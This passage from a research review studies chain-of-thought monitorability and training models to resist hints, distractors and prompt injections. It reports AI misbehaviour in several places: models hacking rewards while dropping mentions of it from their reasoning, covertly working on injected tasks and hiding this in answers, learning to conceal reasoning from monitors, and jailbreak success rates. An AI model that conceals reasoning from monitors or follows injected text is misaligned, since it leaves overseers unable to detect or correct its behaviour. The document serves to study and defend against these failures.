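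A result for Opus 4.8, which predates the Claude 5 models, points the other way. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, attacks on its browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with thinking on and no safeguards. Safeguards reduced this to 0.5%, and turning thinking off as well reduced it to zero, so the safeguards made far more difference here than the thinking did.

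Figures for other developers' models are less useful here because they don't compare levels of reasoning effort. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, attackers had a 9.2% chance of misleading Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash within 15 attempts, but every model on that benchmark had extended thinking on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) compares attack routes instead, reporting that attacks on GPT-5.6 worked more often through tools and outside content than directly.

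Comparisons with thinking turned off may also become rarer. Users of Claude Fable 5.1 can't turn thinking off, so developers would have to compare shorter and longer reasoning in models like this one.

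## What a monitor can see when a model has been misled

An attack success rate doesn't show whether someone reading the chain of thought could have noticed that the model had been misled. Developers want misleading text to influence a model less often, and they want the chain to show the influence when it occurs. A model can meet one of these goals without meeting the other. The table gives the four possibilities for the pen problem, where the right answer is 52.

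| | The chain reports the hint's influence | The chain doesn't report it |
|---|---|---|
| The hint changed the answer | The user guesses 50. The model works out 52, writes that it will defer to the user, and answers 50. | The user guesses 50. The model writes that 12 times 6 is 70, never mentions the guess, and answers 50. |
| The hint changed nothing | The user guesses 52. The model writes that it will trust the user, but would have answered 52 anyway. | The user guesses 50. The model works out 52, perhaps adds that the guess is wrong, and answers 52. |

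A monitor looking for the hint's influence would catch the top-left case, miss the top-right case, and raise a false alarm on the bottom-left case.

Suppose model A follows 40 of 100 wrong hints and discloses 36 of those 40, while model B follows 5 and discloses none. A monitor that catches every disclosed hint would miss 4 wrong answers from A and 5 from B, so the models would look about equally good. Without a monitor, A gives 40 wrong answers and B gives 5. Training can also improve disclosure without making a model follow fewer wrong hints, as CoT Gradient did on harder maths.

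### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations, which take place in 24 environments. In each, a monitor has to work out something about a model's behaviour. There are three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint. The monitor has to find evidence in the chain of why the behaviour changed.
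- Process evaluations use tasks that have only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that researchers can measure reliably without the chain, such as whether a program cheats to pass its tests. The monitor has to predict that behaviour from the model's reasoning or actions.

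A monitor that flags everything catches every influenced answer, and one that flags nothing never raises a false alarm. The score therefore has to count both kinds of mistake:

G-mean = √(TPR × (1 − FPR))

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of uninfluenced answers that it flags. A monitor that flags 80% of influenced answers and 10% of the others has a G-mean of √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. OpenAI plots the square of the G-mean.

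In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could see the model's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned longer. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect when a model changes its behaviour to agree with a user. This is unfortunate because a user's wrong guess is one of the simplest ways to mislead a model.

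Longer reasoning doesn't always help a monitor. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions and found that raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b left the monitor's score roughly unchanged. The questions came from MMLU, where models often settle on an answer before the chain of thought shows it, so the extra text may have revealed little about what caused the answer.

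When a model's chain of thought doesn't reveal enough, a developer can ask the model follow-up questions. OpenAI tried this, asking, for example, whether the model had used the hint in a meaningful way. The questions improved monitoring, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly. Most of the benefit came from the chain of thought the model wrote while considering the question, and less came from its reply. Final reports in the agent experiments were also incomplete, often leaving out the injection.

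### Reinforcement learning and newer models

Reinforcement learning could make chains of thought less informative even when nobody grades them. A limit on length rewards models for writing less, and a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-scoring answers. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large training runs and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI warns that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability.

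Evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* uses two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain contains. Models that had learned to predict text better, and models with certain changes to their architecture, were better at reasoning without a chain. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over its chain. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

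This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a model can gain the ability to control its chain of thought without using it, and the earlier evaluations measured what monitors could actually detect. Controllability had also looked low only a few months before, in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026). Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on controllability than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

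There are signs that actual systems are becoming harder to monitor too. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on pre-release tests of models and concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

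### Paying for a readable chain

A developer might accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model because its chain of thought is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls this sacrifice a monitorability tax. To estimate it, researchers pretrained a family of models with compute that varied by a factor of about 100, trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort.

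A large model that reasons briefly and a smaller model that reasons for longer could reach similar scores on maths, science and coding, but the smaller model was generally easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation per token, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in its chain of thought. The smaller model's longer chains take more compute to generate, and it may also be slightly less capable.

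OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. The researchers also measured capability on tasks similar to those used in training, and they note that the tradeoff could look different if they counted robustness on unfamiliar tasks. Robustness matters here because a developer might choose the smaller model to catch hints and injections, and if that model is also easier to mislead, the monitor has more failures to catch. The recovery experiments don't settle whether smaller models are easier to mislead, since larger models recovered better from changes partway through a chain of reasoning but worse from short irrelevant openings.

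### Training a model to disclose a hint

Hase and Potts tried to improve the chain directly. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), rewards a chain if it helps another model predict what the first model would do in a slightly different situation. For hints, which they call cues, it works like this:

1. The researchers add a cue to a question with two possible answers, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of them. About 80% of the cues favour the wrong answer.
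2. The model answers the question with the cue and again without it.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue and the model's chain and answer. It then predicts the model's answer to the question without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the chain to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to write a chain from which the simulator predicts correctly.
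5. Training makes the chains that led to correct predictions more likely and the others less likely.

Using the earlier notation, with g for the simulator and y and y_h for the model's answers without and with the hint, the basic score is:

F = 1 if g(x_h, c_h, y_h, x) = y; otherwise F = 0

Suppose the model answers 50 when the user guesses 50, but 52 when there is no guess. A chain that reads "I get 52, but I'll go with the user" lets the simulator predict 52 and scores 1. A chain with a multiplication error makes the simulator predict 50 and scores 0. If the hint had no effect, a chain that claims to have deferred to it would also mislead the simulator, so the model can't do well by always claiming that it deferred.

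CST raised the monitor's G-mean for gpt-oss-120b by 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions. A monitor that saw only the answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the chains of thought. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers that the monitor caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false positives below 3%. Those rates imply a G-mean gain of about 58 points, which is above the published range, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs or averages.

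Prompting Qwen3-235B to be honest raised its score by at most 11 points, compared with 36 for CST, even though the best prompt described exactly how the test worked. Reinforcement learning without rewritten chains was slower and lengthened the average chain from 137 to 187 words. With rewriting, chains averaged 133 words and the monitor did better on unfamiliar cues (81% versus about 67%), so a chain doesn't have to be long to reveal a hint's influence.

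The training carried over to cues and question sets the models hadn't seen. But it barely helped with cues that steer models away from an answer, such as a fake programmer's comment marking one option as incorrect. CST raised the G-mean from 53% to 57% for these dissuading cues, compared with 34% to 72% for persuading ones. Dissuading cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often as persuading ones did (18% versus 22%).

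Unfamiliar cues can't explain this failure, because the researchers used the same four dissuading cues in training and testing. The model fitted its training examples perfectly but didn't generalize to new questions. Hase and Potts connect this with language models' difficulty with negation. Whatever the reason, a monitor that works well on "the answer is B" could miss text that steers a model away from the right answer.

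CST also depends on the model's input showing which cue to explain. When the researchers put the cue only in the question whose answer the simulator had to predict, the model often discussed the wrong cue. On more varied changes to the question, the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points at most. The cues are artificial, and Hase and Potts present them as a way to test faithfulness, not as a model of any particular threat.

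### Whether the models stopped following the hints

Hase and Potts deliberately take no position on whether a model should follow a cue. A model can defer to the Stanford professor however often, as long as its chain of thought makes this clear. In one example, a comment marks the wrong answer to a physics question as correct. After CST, gpt-oss-120b works out the right answer, writes that the comment "seems wrong physically", and follows it anyway. A monitor reading this chain could easily tell that the model followed the comment, but a user who saw only the answer would still be misled.

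Hase and Potts chose a setting that kept the rate at which models followed cues roughly constant. Training gives extra weight to an example when its chain of thought corrects the simulator's prediction. This mostly happens when the cue has changed the answer, because a simulator that hasn't seen the chain rarely predicts that change. Such an example contains both a chain that discloses the cue's influence and an answer that follows the cue, so training encourages both.

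With a weight above 5, models could become more likely to follow cues. At 5, the larger models followed cues about as often as before. Below 5, disclosure could improve while models followed fewer cues, so disclosure and resistance to cues don't have to conflict. The 35-point gain in disclosure came from a method that didn't change resistance, and a developer who cares about both could probably choose a better setting.

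### When robustness training damages the chain

CST grades the text of the chain, a practice many developers avoid. OpenAI describes the chain as a private space where a model can think without punishment, and says this helps keep the chain informative. But grading a chain doesn't always make it misleading, and in 2026 researchers proposed a framework for predicting when it will.

The framework divides the total reward into two parts. An output reward depends only on the final result and so shapes the computation that produces it. A chain reward depends only on what the model writes in its chain. The relation between them can take three forms:

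- The rewards are aligned if writing a high-scoring chain makes the model do work that improves the output. Rewarding correct steps in the pen problem is an example.
- They are orthogonal if the model can earn the chain reward and still describe its computation accurately. A reward for writing in capital letters would probably be harmless for this reason, since a model can explain itself in capitals.
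- They are in conflict if no high-scoring chain can describe the computation that earns the output reward. For example, a coding model might earn a reward for passing tests by cheating and lose reward whenever its chain mentions cheating. It can satisfy both by cheating without mentioning it.

The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks, writing code that contained a backdoor and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. In the coin task, a conflicting penalty on length led the model to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to satisfy, which may explain why some earlier experiments penalised chains of thought without visibly reducing monitorability.

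The framework assumes that the chain of thought starts out transparent and contains the important reasoning. It is therefore less useful for easy questions, where the chain may carry little information about the answer to begin with.

The framework suggests that penalising every mention of a hint, such as a user's guess, can be harmless or harmful depending on the training set. If the guesses don't help the model find the right answer, it can leave them out of both its chain and its calculation, and the chain remains accurate. But if the guesses are usually right, as the professor's hints were in the arithmetic training by Jia and colleagues, the model gets more reward by using them. It then has an incentive to follow the guess without mentioning it.

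A developer could also undermine CST by penalising a model whenever a monitor reads a confession in its chain. It would be safer to compare the model's answers with and without the hint and penalise the change, since this doesn't require reading the chain. The penalty could still affect the chain indirectly, for the reasons OpenAI gives about avoiding certain lines of thought, but it would not directly penalise the model for an honest chain.

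### The accidental penalty at Google

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

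Cheng quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which describes a small run that was not part of any production model. The 61% refers to the frequency of words associated with hacking. Meanwhile, features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, so anyone who judged progress by the chains of thought would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

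If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126, and the number it left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46. Because the number it mentioned would have fallen by only about a tenth, most of the 61% drop would have come from the model writing less about each one. A monitor that needed only one mention would still have caught nearly two thirds of the later shortcuts.

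In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate. This supports Google's view that pressure on the chain of thought caused the change, though the runs were small. The incident fits what the framework describes as a conflict, because shortcuts presumably still earned a reward while mentioning them didn't. Google treats the incident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

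Further training may repair a damaged chain. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards chains for their mutual information with the model's output, which is how much knowing the chain reduces uncertainty about the output. This stage requires no monitor or labels. It improved monitorability in three sets of models with damaged chains, including some that had learned to hide their reasoning from a monitor. In undamaged models, it made the chain more relevant to the final answer. However, a chain could be highly informative about the answer without revealing that a number in it came from a hostile web page.

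### Whether needing to reason protects a model

If a model can't reach an answer without working through the steps, a hint might rarely replace them. A small experiment posted on an online forum tested this on three open models. The researcher added a wrong suggestion to 500 GSM8K problems, which require calculation, and to 1,200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and CommonsenseQA, which mostly require recall. A prompt might say that the user thinks the answer is C but wants the model to check. The table shows how often the suggestion changed the model's answer to the wrong one and, for the recall questions, how often the model mentioned the suggestion when it had followed it.

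| Model | Misled on maths | Misled on recall | Mentioned the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 4.4% | 27 of 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 2.2% | 17.5% | 108 of 210 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0% | 40.8% | 1 of 489 |

The difference between maths and recall is far too large to be chance. Gemma was misled most often and almost never disclosed it, although its responses were also much shorter. A weaker language-model judge found disclosure in 7% to 18% of Gemma's cases, apparently because it counted answers that matched the suggestion as admissions of using it. The researcher read 50 of Gemma's responses and found no real admission, so a poor monitor can overstate how often a model discloses that it was misled.

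Across all three models, only 13 maths answers changed to the suggested one, which is too few to show whether needing to reason makes a model more likely to disclose a hint.

It also doesn't show that needing to reason protected the models. A model can check a suggested number by doing the sum, but it can't work out a fact it doesn't remember, and deferring to the user may even be sensible when it has no better guess. The maths problems also had open answers, while the recall questions were multiple choice, so a model unsure between two options could easily switch to the suggested one. There was no neutral remark for comparison, so some of the switches may have come from the change in wording.

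Other experiments suggest that checking matters more than needing to reason. The models tested on DAPO-Math also had to reason, but they still followed some wrong hints, probably because they couldn't solve all of the problems. Where the error appears also matters. Planted errors spread more on harder tasks, so needing to reason could protect a model from a suggested answer in the prompt but expose it to a false step in its own chain of thought.

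A better test would use problems that require calculation but include a claim the model can't check by calculating. If the user says that a thirteenth box of pens arrived after the shop opened, the model still has to multiply and subtract, but the arithmetic gives it no reason to doubt the extra box.

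## Training models to use relevant steps and ignore irrelevant ones

The answer to the pen problem should change from 52 to 58 if a thirteenth box of pens really did arrive, but it should never change because of the colour of the caps. A selective model gets both cases right, though many tests cover only one. Tests that plant errors or delete steps measure how readily an answer changes, while tests that add distractors measure how often it changes when it shouldn't.

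Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a faint signal from noise, combines the two halves. Let H be the share of relevant edits that change a model's answer, and F the share of irrelevant edits that do. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.30) is about −0.52. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of edit better. With invented numbers:

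| Case | Relevant edits that change the answer | Irrelevant edits that change the answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 30% | 1.37 |
| More responsive, equally selective | 95% | 61% | 1.37 |
| More responsive and more selective | 95% | 20% | 2.49 |

Each edit can be pictured as producing an internal signal of how much it matters, with the answer changing when that signal passes a threshold. In the middle row, the threshold is lower, so more relevant and irrelevant edits change the answer. In the last row, the signals for the two kinds of edit are also further apart.

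Training that ties a model's answer to its chain of thought could lower the model's threshold for using a step, or it could raise d′, the model's ability to distinguish relevant steps from irrelevant text. If it only lowers the threshold, the model becomes easier to mislead. But d′ is not fixed at 1.37, so the trade-off between following relevant steps and ignoring irrelevant text is not inevitable.

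d′ depends on the edits as well as the model, because almost any model can ignore an obviously irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather. This makes d′ useful only for comparing models on the same edits.

### Training on both kinds of context

The idea of training both halves together is older than today's reasoning models. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, studied models that answer a question with the help of a supplied passage. They wanted a model to follow a relevant passage even when it contradicted what the model had memorised, and to fall back on its memory when the passage was irrelevant. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), uses several kinds of example:

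- With a relevant passage, the target is the correct answer.
- With a counterfactual passage, the target is the false answer that the passage supports. One passage says that Warsaw Pact officials met in Russia to dissolve the alliance, when they actually met in Hungary, and the model learns to answer "Russia".
- With an irrelevant passage or none, the target is whatever the original model answered without a passage.

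The target also includes a label indicating whether the answer came from the passage. This is an early form of disclosure, though a model could learn to write the label without it accurately describing what produced the answer.

Li and colleagues tested models with 3 to 540 billion parameters. For the largest, KAFT scored 24 times as high as ordinary fine-tuning at following counterfactual passages and 6 times as high at not copying from irrelevant ones. Removing either the counterfactual or the irrelevant examples from training mainly damaged the corresponding ability. Counterfactual examples made models slightly worse at ignoring irrelevant passages, but this loss was small compared with the gain in following counterfactual ones.

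Cleaner training data also helped. Ordinary fine-tuning data often pairs a question with a passage that doesn't contain the correct answer, which teaches a model to disregard passages. After training on such data, a 62-billion-parameter model followed counterfactual passages 15% of the time. Removing most of the mismatched examples raised this to 52%, even without adding counterfactual examples. Rewarding a model only for correct answers may similarly teach it to disregard its chain of thought, since it is also rewarded for correct answers that don't follow from the chain.

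The test of whether models ignored irrelevant passages was lenient. A response passed if fewer than half of its words appeared in the passage, even if it was wrong. When asked how British art had survived in Normandy, the KAFT model answered "In museums", which passes.

A more serious limitation for safety is that a relevant passage can be false. Li and colleagues call a passage relevant if it implies an answer, so a hostile page stating that the shop opened 13 boxes is relevant, and KAFT trains the model to base its answer on it. For future work, they suggest ranking sources by trustworthiness, which would require information about where each passage came from.

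*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) took up the second half of the problem for models that look up documents. More recently, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, described both halves as rules about pairs of inputs. If f(x) is the model's answer to x, and g is a change to x, then:

irrelevant change: f(g(x)) = f(x)

relevant change: f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

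The first rule is called invariance and the second equivariance. Adding the blue caps should leave the answer at 52, while adding a box should increase it by 6, the change g′ represents here. Pres and colleagues propose penalising the model for breaking these rules alongside ordinary training, which matters because a model that answers 52 to every question never breaks the first rule.

### Practice with distractors

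The most obvious remedy is to train on problems that contain distractors. Yang and colleagues, who built GSM-DC, did this with a 1-billion-parameter model and 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. The table shows how often the model got every step right, depending on the distractors in its training data.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, clean | Up to 15 steps, distractors | 16 to 22 steps, clean | 16 to 22 steps, distractors |
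|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Mixed | 78.1% | 73.2% | 15.6% | 15.3% |

Training with many distractors reduced the drop in score caused by distractors on the shorter problems from 46 points to 4, and the model did as well as before on clean problems. This looks like a real gain in selectivity, because solving a clean problem requires the model to use the relevant quantities. Training with few distractors made the drop even smaller, but partly because the model got worse on clean problems, so a small drop alone doesn't show selectivity.

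The gain on longer problems was modest. The best model solved only 19.9% of the longer problems without distractors, so most of its failures on longer problems had little to do with distractors. Yang and colleagues also trained a second model to recognise chains with planted irrelevant steps or arithmetic errors, and used it to choose among possible next steps. This raised the best model's score on longer problems with distractors from 18.6% to 24.2%. But the training and test problems came from the same templates, so the results may not apply to ordinary text.

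Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on the more varied tasks in *Lost in the Noise*. The table gives harmonic-mean scores with hard negatives, which are distractors written to resemble the question.

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
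| The same, plus a reward for finding the useful passage | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting earlier skills. Methods that rewrite or reorganise the context before the model answers helped little, partly because distractors can also mislead the language models they use.

In the last remedy, the model copies or paraphrases the useful information into a marked part of its chain, and a judge model checks it against a reference. Lee and colleagues emphasise the extra reward for this step, but it added only about 2 points to each score. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from rewarding the answer. The largest published gain appears to be a mistake, because it relies on an average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, while the individual scores average 44.6.

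Copying the right passage doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. The judge checks what the model copied, so a model could earn the extra reward and then answer from memory. To test for this, researchers could alter the copied passage and see whether the answer changes.

Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 2,000 examples to train Qwen3-8B to ignore leftover instructions in a text. The reward was the share of the DistractionIF benchmark's pass conditions that a response met. The pass rate on DistractionIF rose from 54% to 66% when the real instruction and the text came in one message, the only arrangement used in training, and from 60% to 75.5% when the real instruction was in the system prompt.

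Scores on two general tests of following instructions rose by less than a point, so the model hadn't become worse at following instructions in general. But those tests don't cover cases where the user wants the model to follow instructions inside a document, such as an editor's notes. A model that had learned to ignore all such instructions could still pass DistractionIF. The training examples also came from the same process as the benchmark, so the model may have learned to recognise particular kinds of leftover text.

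### Practice with hostile tasks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, studied injections that give the model a second problem to solve. For example, when a model is judging which of two responses is better, an attacker might hide a maths problem in one response and tell the model to solve it and then prefer that response.

The defence trains models on prompts that contain irrelevant tasks. The models first learn to imitate about 5,100 responses that ignore these tasks. They then learn from 1,500 pairs of responses to prefer the one that stayed on task. The table shows accuracy under attack before and after this training.

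| Model | General knowledge | Maths | Judging responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.7% → 60.6% | 42.8% → 89.1% | 3.1% → 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 57.8% | 28.3% → 76.0% | 5.8% → 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 30.2% → 39.0% | 77.9% → 81.7% | 5.2% → 3.2% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 7.2% → 55.1% | 37.5% → 79.3% | 2.4% → 15.2% |

The gains are large but uneven, and the DeepSeek model became slightly worse at judging responses. Qwen3-8B's 57.8% on general knowledge is also well below the 84.0% it scored before training without an attack. Imitating good responses produced most of the improvement, while learning from the pairs alone improved results very little.

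Zhang and colleagues also studied undefended models that an attack had distracted. In 75% of DeepSeek-R1's distracted responses, the model worked on the injected task in its chain of thought but hid this in its answer, which the researchers call covert compliance. This would mislead a user who sees only the answer, but a monitor that reads the chain could catch it.

The defence might make attacks harder for a monitor to notice. Zhang and colleagues chose training responses partly by how many sentences helped answer the real question, which favours responses that say little about the injected task. A model could learn not to mention attacks, and might then stay silent even when one succeeds.

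They also argue that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models easier to distract. But in their published figures, the model labelled as having had that training scored higher under every attack, so either the labels or the conclusion must be the wrong way round.

### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt with a cue as it would without the cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) records the model's response to the prompt without the cue, then trains the model to give the same response when the cue is present. Activation consistency training (ACT) makes the model's internal activations on the two prompts more alike.

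ACT and BCT both reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. They differed more on jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get the model to comply. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time after ACT and 5.7% after BCT. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful after BCT, 75.5% compared with 88.3% after ACT.

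BCT made the model refuse more harmful and harmless requests, but it also separated the two better than ACT did. If refusals of harmful requests count as hits and refusals of harmless ones as false alarms, d′ is about 2.27 for BCT and 1.49 for ACT, so the extra refusals weren't just a change of threshold. They were still a real drawback for people with harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained this way might learn to ignore too much. They ran Gemini with thinking turned off, so their results can't show how the training affects a chain of thought.

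#### What happens to correct cues

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested whether models still benefit from a user's correct suggestions after four kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. The models had 2 and 8 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions without a chain of thought.

All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often. But on questions that the models got wrong unaided, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The drop for correct suggestions minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points. In signal-detection terms, the threshold for following a suggestion rose, while d′, which measures how well the models distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones, barely changed.

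The training data help explain this. About 80% of the suggestions were wrong, and BCT's target was always the model's own unaided answer. On 144 of the 239 questions with a correct suggestion, the smaller model's own answer differed from the suggestion, so BCT trained it to reject the correct suggestion. When Gupta and colleagues used the true answers to correct or remove such targets, the model kept more of the benefit from correct suggestions but also followed more wrong ones.

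The test is demanding because a model that can't answer a question has little basis for judging someone else's answer, so ignoring an unsupported guess may be reasonable. The test would be fairer if the suggestion came with a reason the model could check.

The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In the training data, the suggestion came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the problem. This is a serious weakness for agents, because web pages and tool outputs usually arrive after the user's request.

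Gupta and colleagues then took a small set of attention heads that carry suggestions to the answer and reset them to their state without the suggestion. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, so the training had weakened this route without removing it. They point to other work in which models were rewarded for correct answers and the suggestions were right half the time. Those models still did well when the suggestion was right, probably because the reward never favoured ignoring a correct suggestion.

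#### Keeping the chain honest

BCT has another drawback for models that write out their reasoning. Its training targets come from prompts without the cue, so they never mention it. The model therefore learns not to mention the cue in its reasoning, even where it might otherwise have written that the user's guess was wrong.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tried to avoid this by comparing only how often the model gives the suggested answer. The reward for each response is:

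R = −(p_cue − p_clean)(T − p_cue)

p_cue is the share of responses that give the suggested answer when the cue is present, and p_clean is the share when it is absent. T is 1 if the response being scored gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. If p_cue is 40% and p_clean is 5%, a response that gives the suggested answer earns −0.35 × 0.60, or −0.21, and any other response earns +0.14. The wording of the chain doesn't affect the reward.

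The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on one kind of cue and tested them on six. On the five kinds not used in training, rate matching reduced cue following as much as BCT for Llama and more than BCT for gpt-oss. When the answer switched to the one a cue suggested, BCT made the chains of thought much less likely to mention the cue. Rate matching mostly preserved these mentions, although gpt-oss less often mentioned the kind of cue used in training.

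Disclosure can drop after training even if the model is no less likely to disclose the cues that affect its answers. The test questions were so hard that accuracy never exceeded about 25%, and some answers probably switched by chance. If training removes switches caused by a cue, chance switches make up a larger share of those that remain, and the chain of thought is less likely to mention a cue that had no effect. But this can't be the whole explanation, because BCT reduced disclosure on unfamiliar cues in gpt-oss without reducing how often the model followed them on average.

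### A test that would decide the question

None of these experiments measured how much the answer depends on the content of the chain. The table shows what each one checked besides resistance to misleading text.

| Training | Use of relevant material | Dependence on the chain | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors in maths (Yang and colleagues) | Clean problems | No | No |
| Reward for the useful passage (Lee and colleagues) | Passage copied correctly | No | No |
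| Leftover instructions (Su and colleagues) | Ordinary instructions | No | No |
| Hostile tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | The original task | No | Before training only |
| BCT and ACT (Irpan and colleagues) | Ordinary questions, harmless requests | No | No |
| Four consistency methods (Gupta and colleagues) | Correct suggestions | No | No |
| Rate matching (Imran and colleagues) | Clean questions | No | Yes |

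A decisive test would compare models that differ only in whether they were trained with a dependence objective such as CoT Gradient. The two DAPO-Math models nearly meet this condition. Researchers could also train a copy of each with distractors, then compare all four models to see whether distractor training offsets any harm from greater dependence. They should repeat each training run several times, because two runs of the same method can differ by chance.

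Existing benchmarks could supply most of the material:

- **Relevant edits** could come from GSM-DC's problem generator. Researchers would move one necessary quantity out of the prompt and into the start of the chain, then change it. The problems should use ordinary arithmetic, because GSM-DC's small range of answers makes lucky guesses common.
- **Irrelevant insertions** could use GSM-DC's unneeded quantities and the hard negatives from *Lost in the Noise*, placed at the same point in the chain.
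- **Injected text** could include the leftover instructions from DistractionIF, the hostile tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, and thought injections. These belong in documents and tool outputs, where an attacker could really put them.
- **Disclosure** could use the cues from Imran and colleagues and OpenAI's G-mean, which penalises a monitor for both missed cases and false alarms.

A test that plants errors in a model's chain of thought can penalise the model for correcting them. This problem is avoided if the quantity being altered appears only in the chain of thought and not in the prompt. The model then has no reason to reject the altered number, so its answer should change when the number does.

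Suppose the ordinary model changes its answer after 60% of relevant edits and 10% of irrelevant insertions, which gives a d′ of 1.53. If the model trained with the dependence objective changes its answer after 90% and 40%, its d′ is the same, so the training has made it easier to distract without making it more selective. If the rates are instead 90% and 15%, its d′ is 2.32. It is then much better at telling the two kinds of text apart, though it is distracted slightly more often than the ordinary model, which distractor training might correct.

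Injected text needs a separate score, because a model could ignore every irrelevant detail, such as a blue cap, and still act on a forged thought. False claims that the model can't check, such as a web page's report of a thirteenth box, also need their own score. That score should measure whether the model's chain of thought names the source of the claim.
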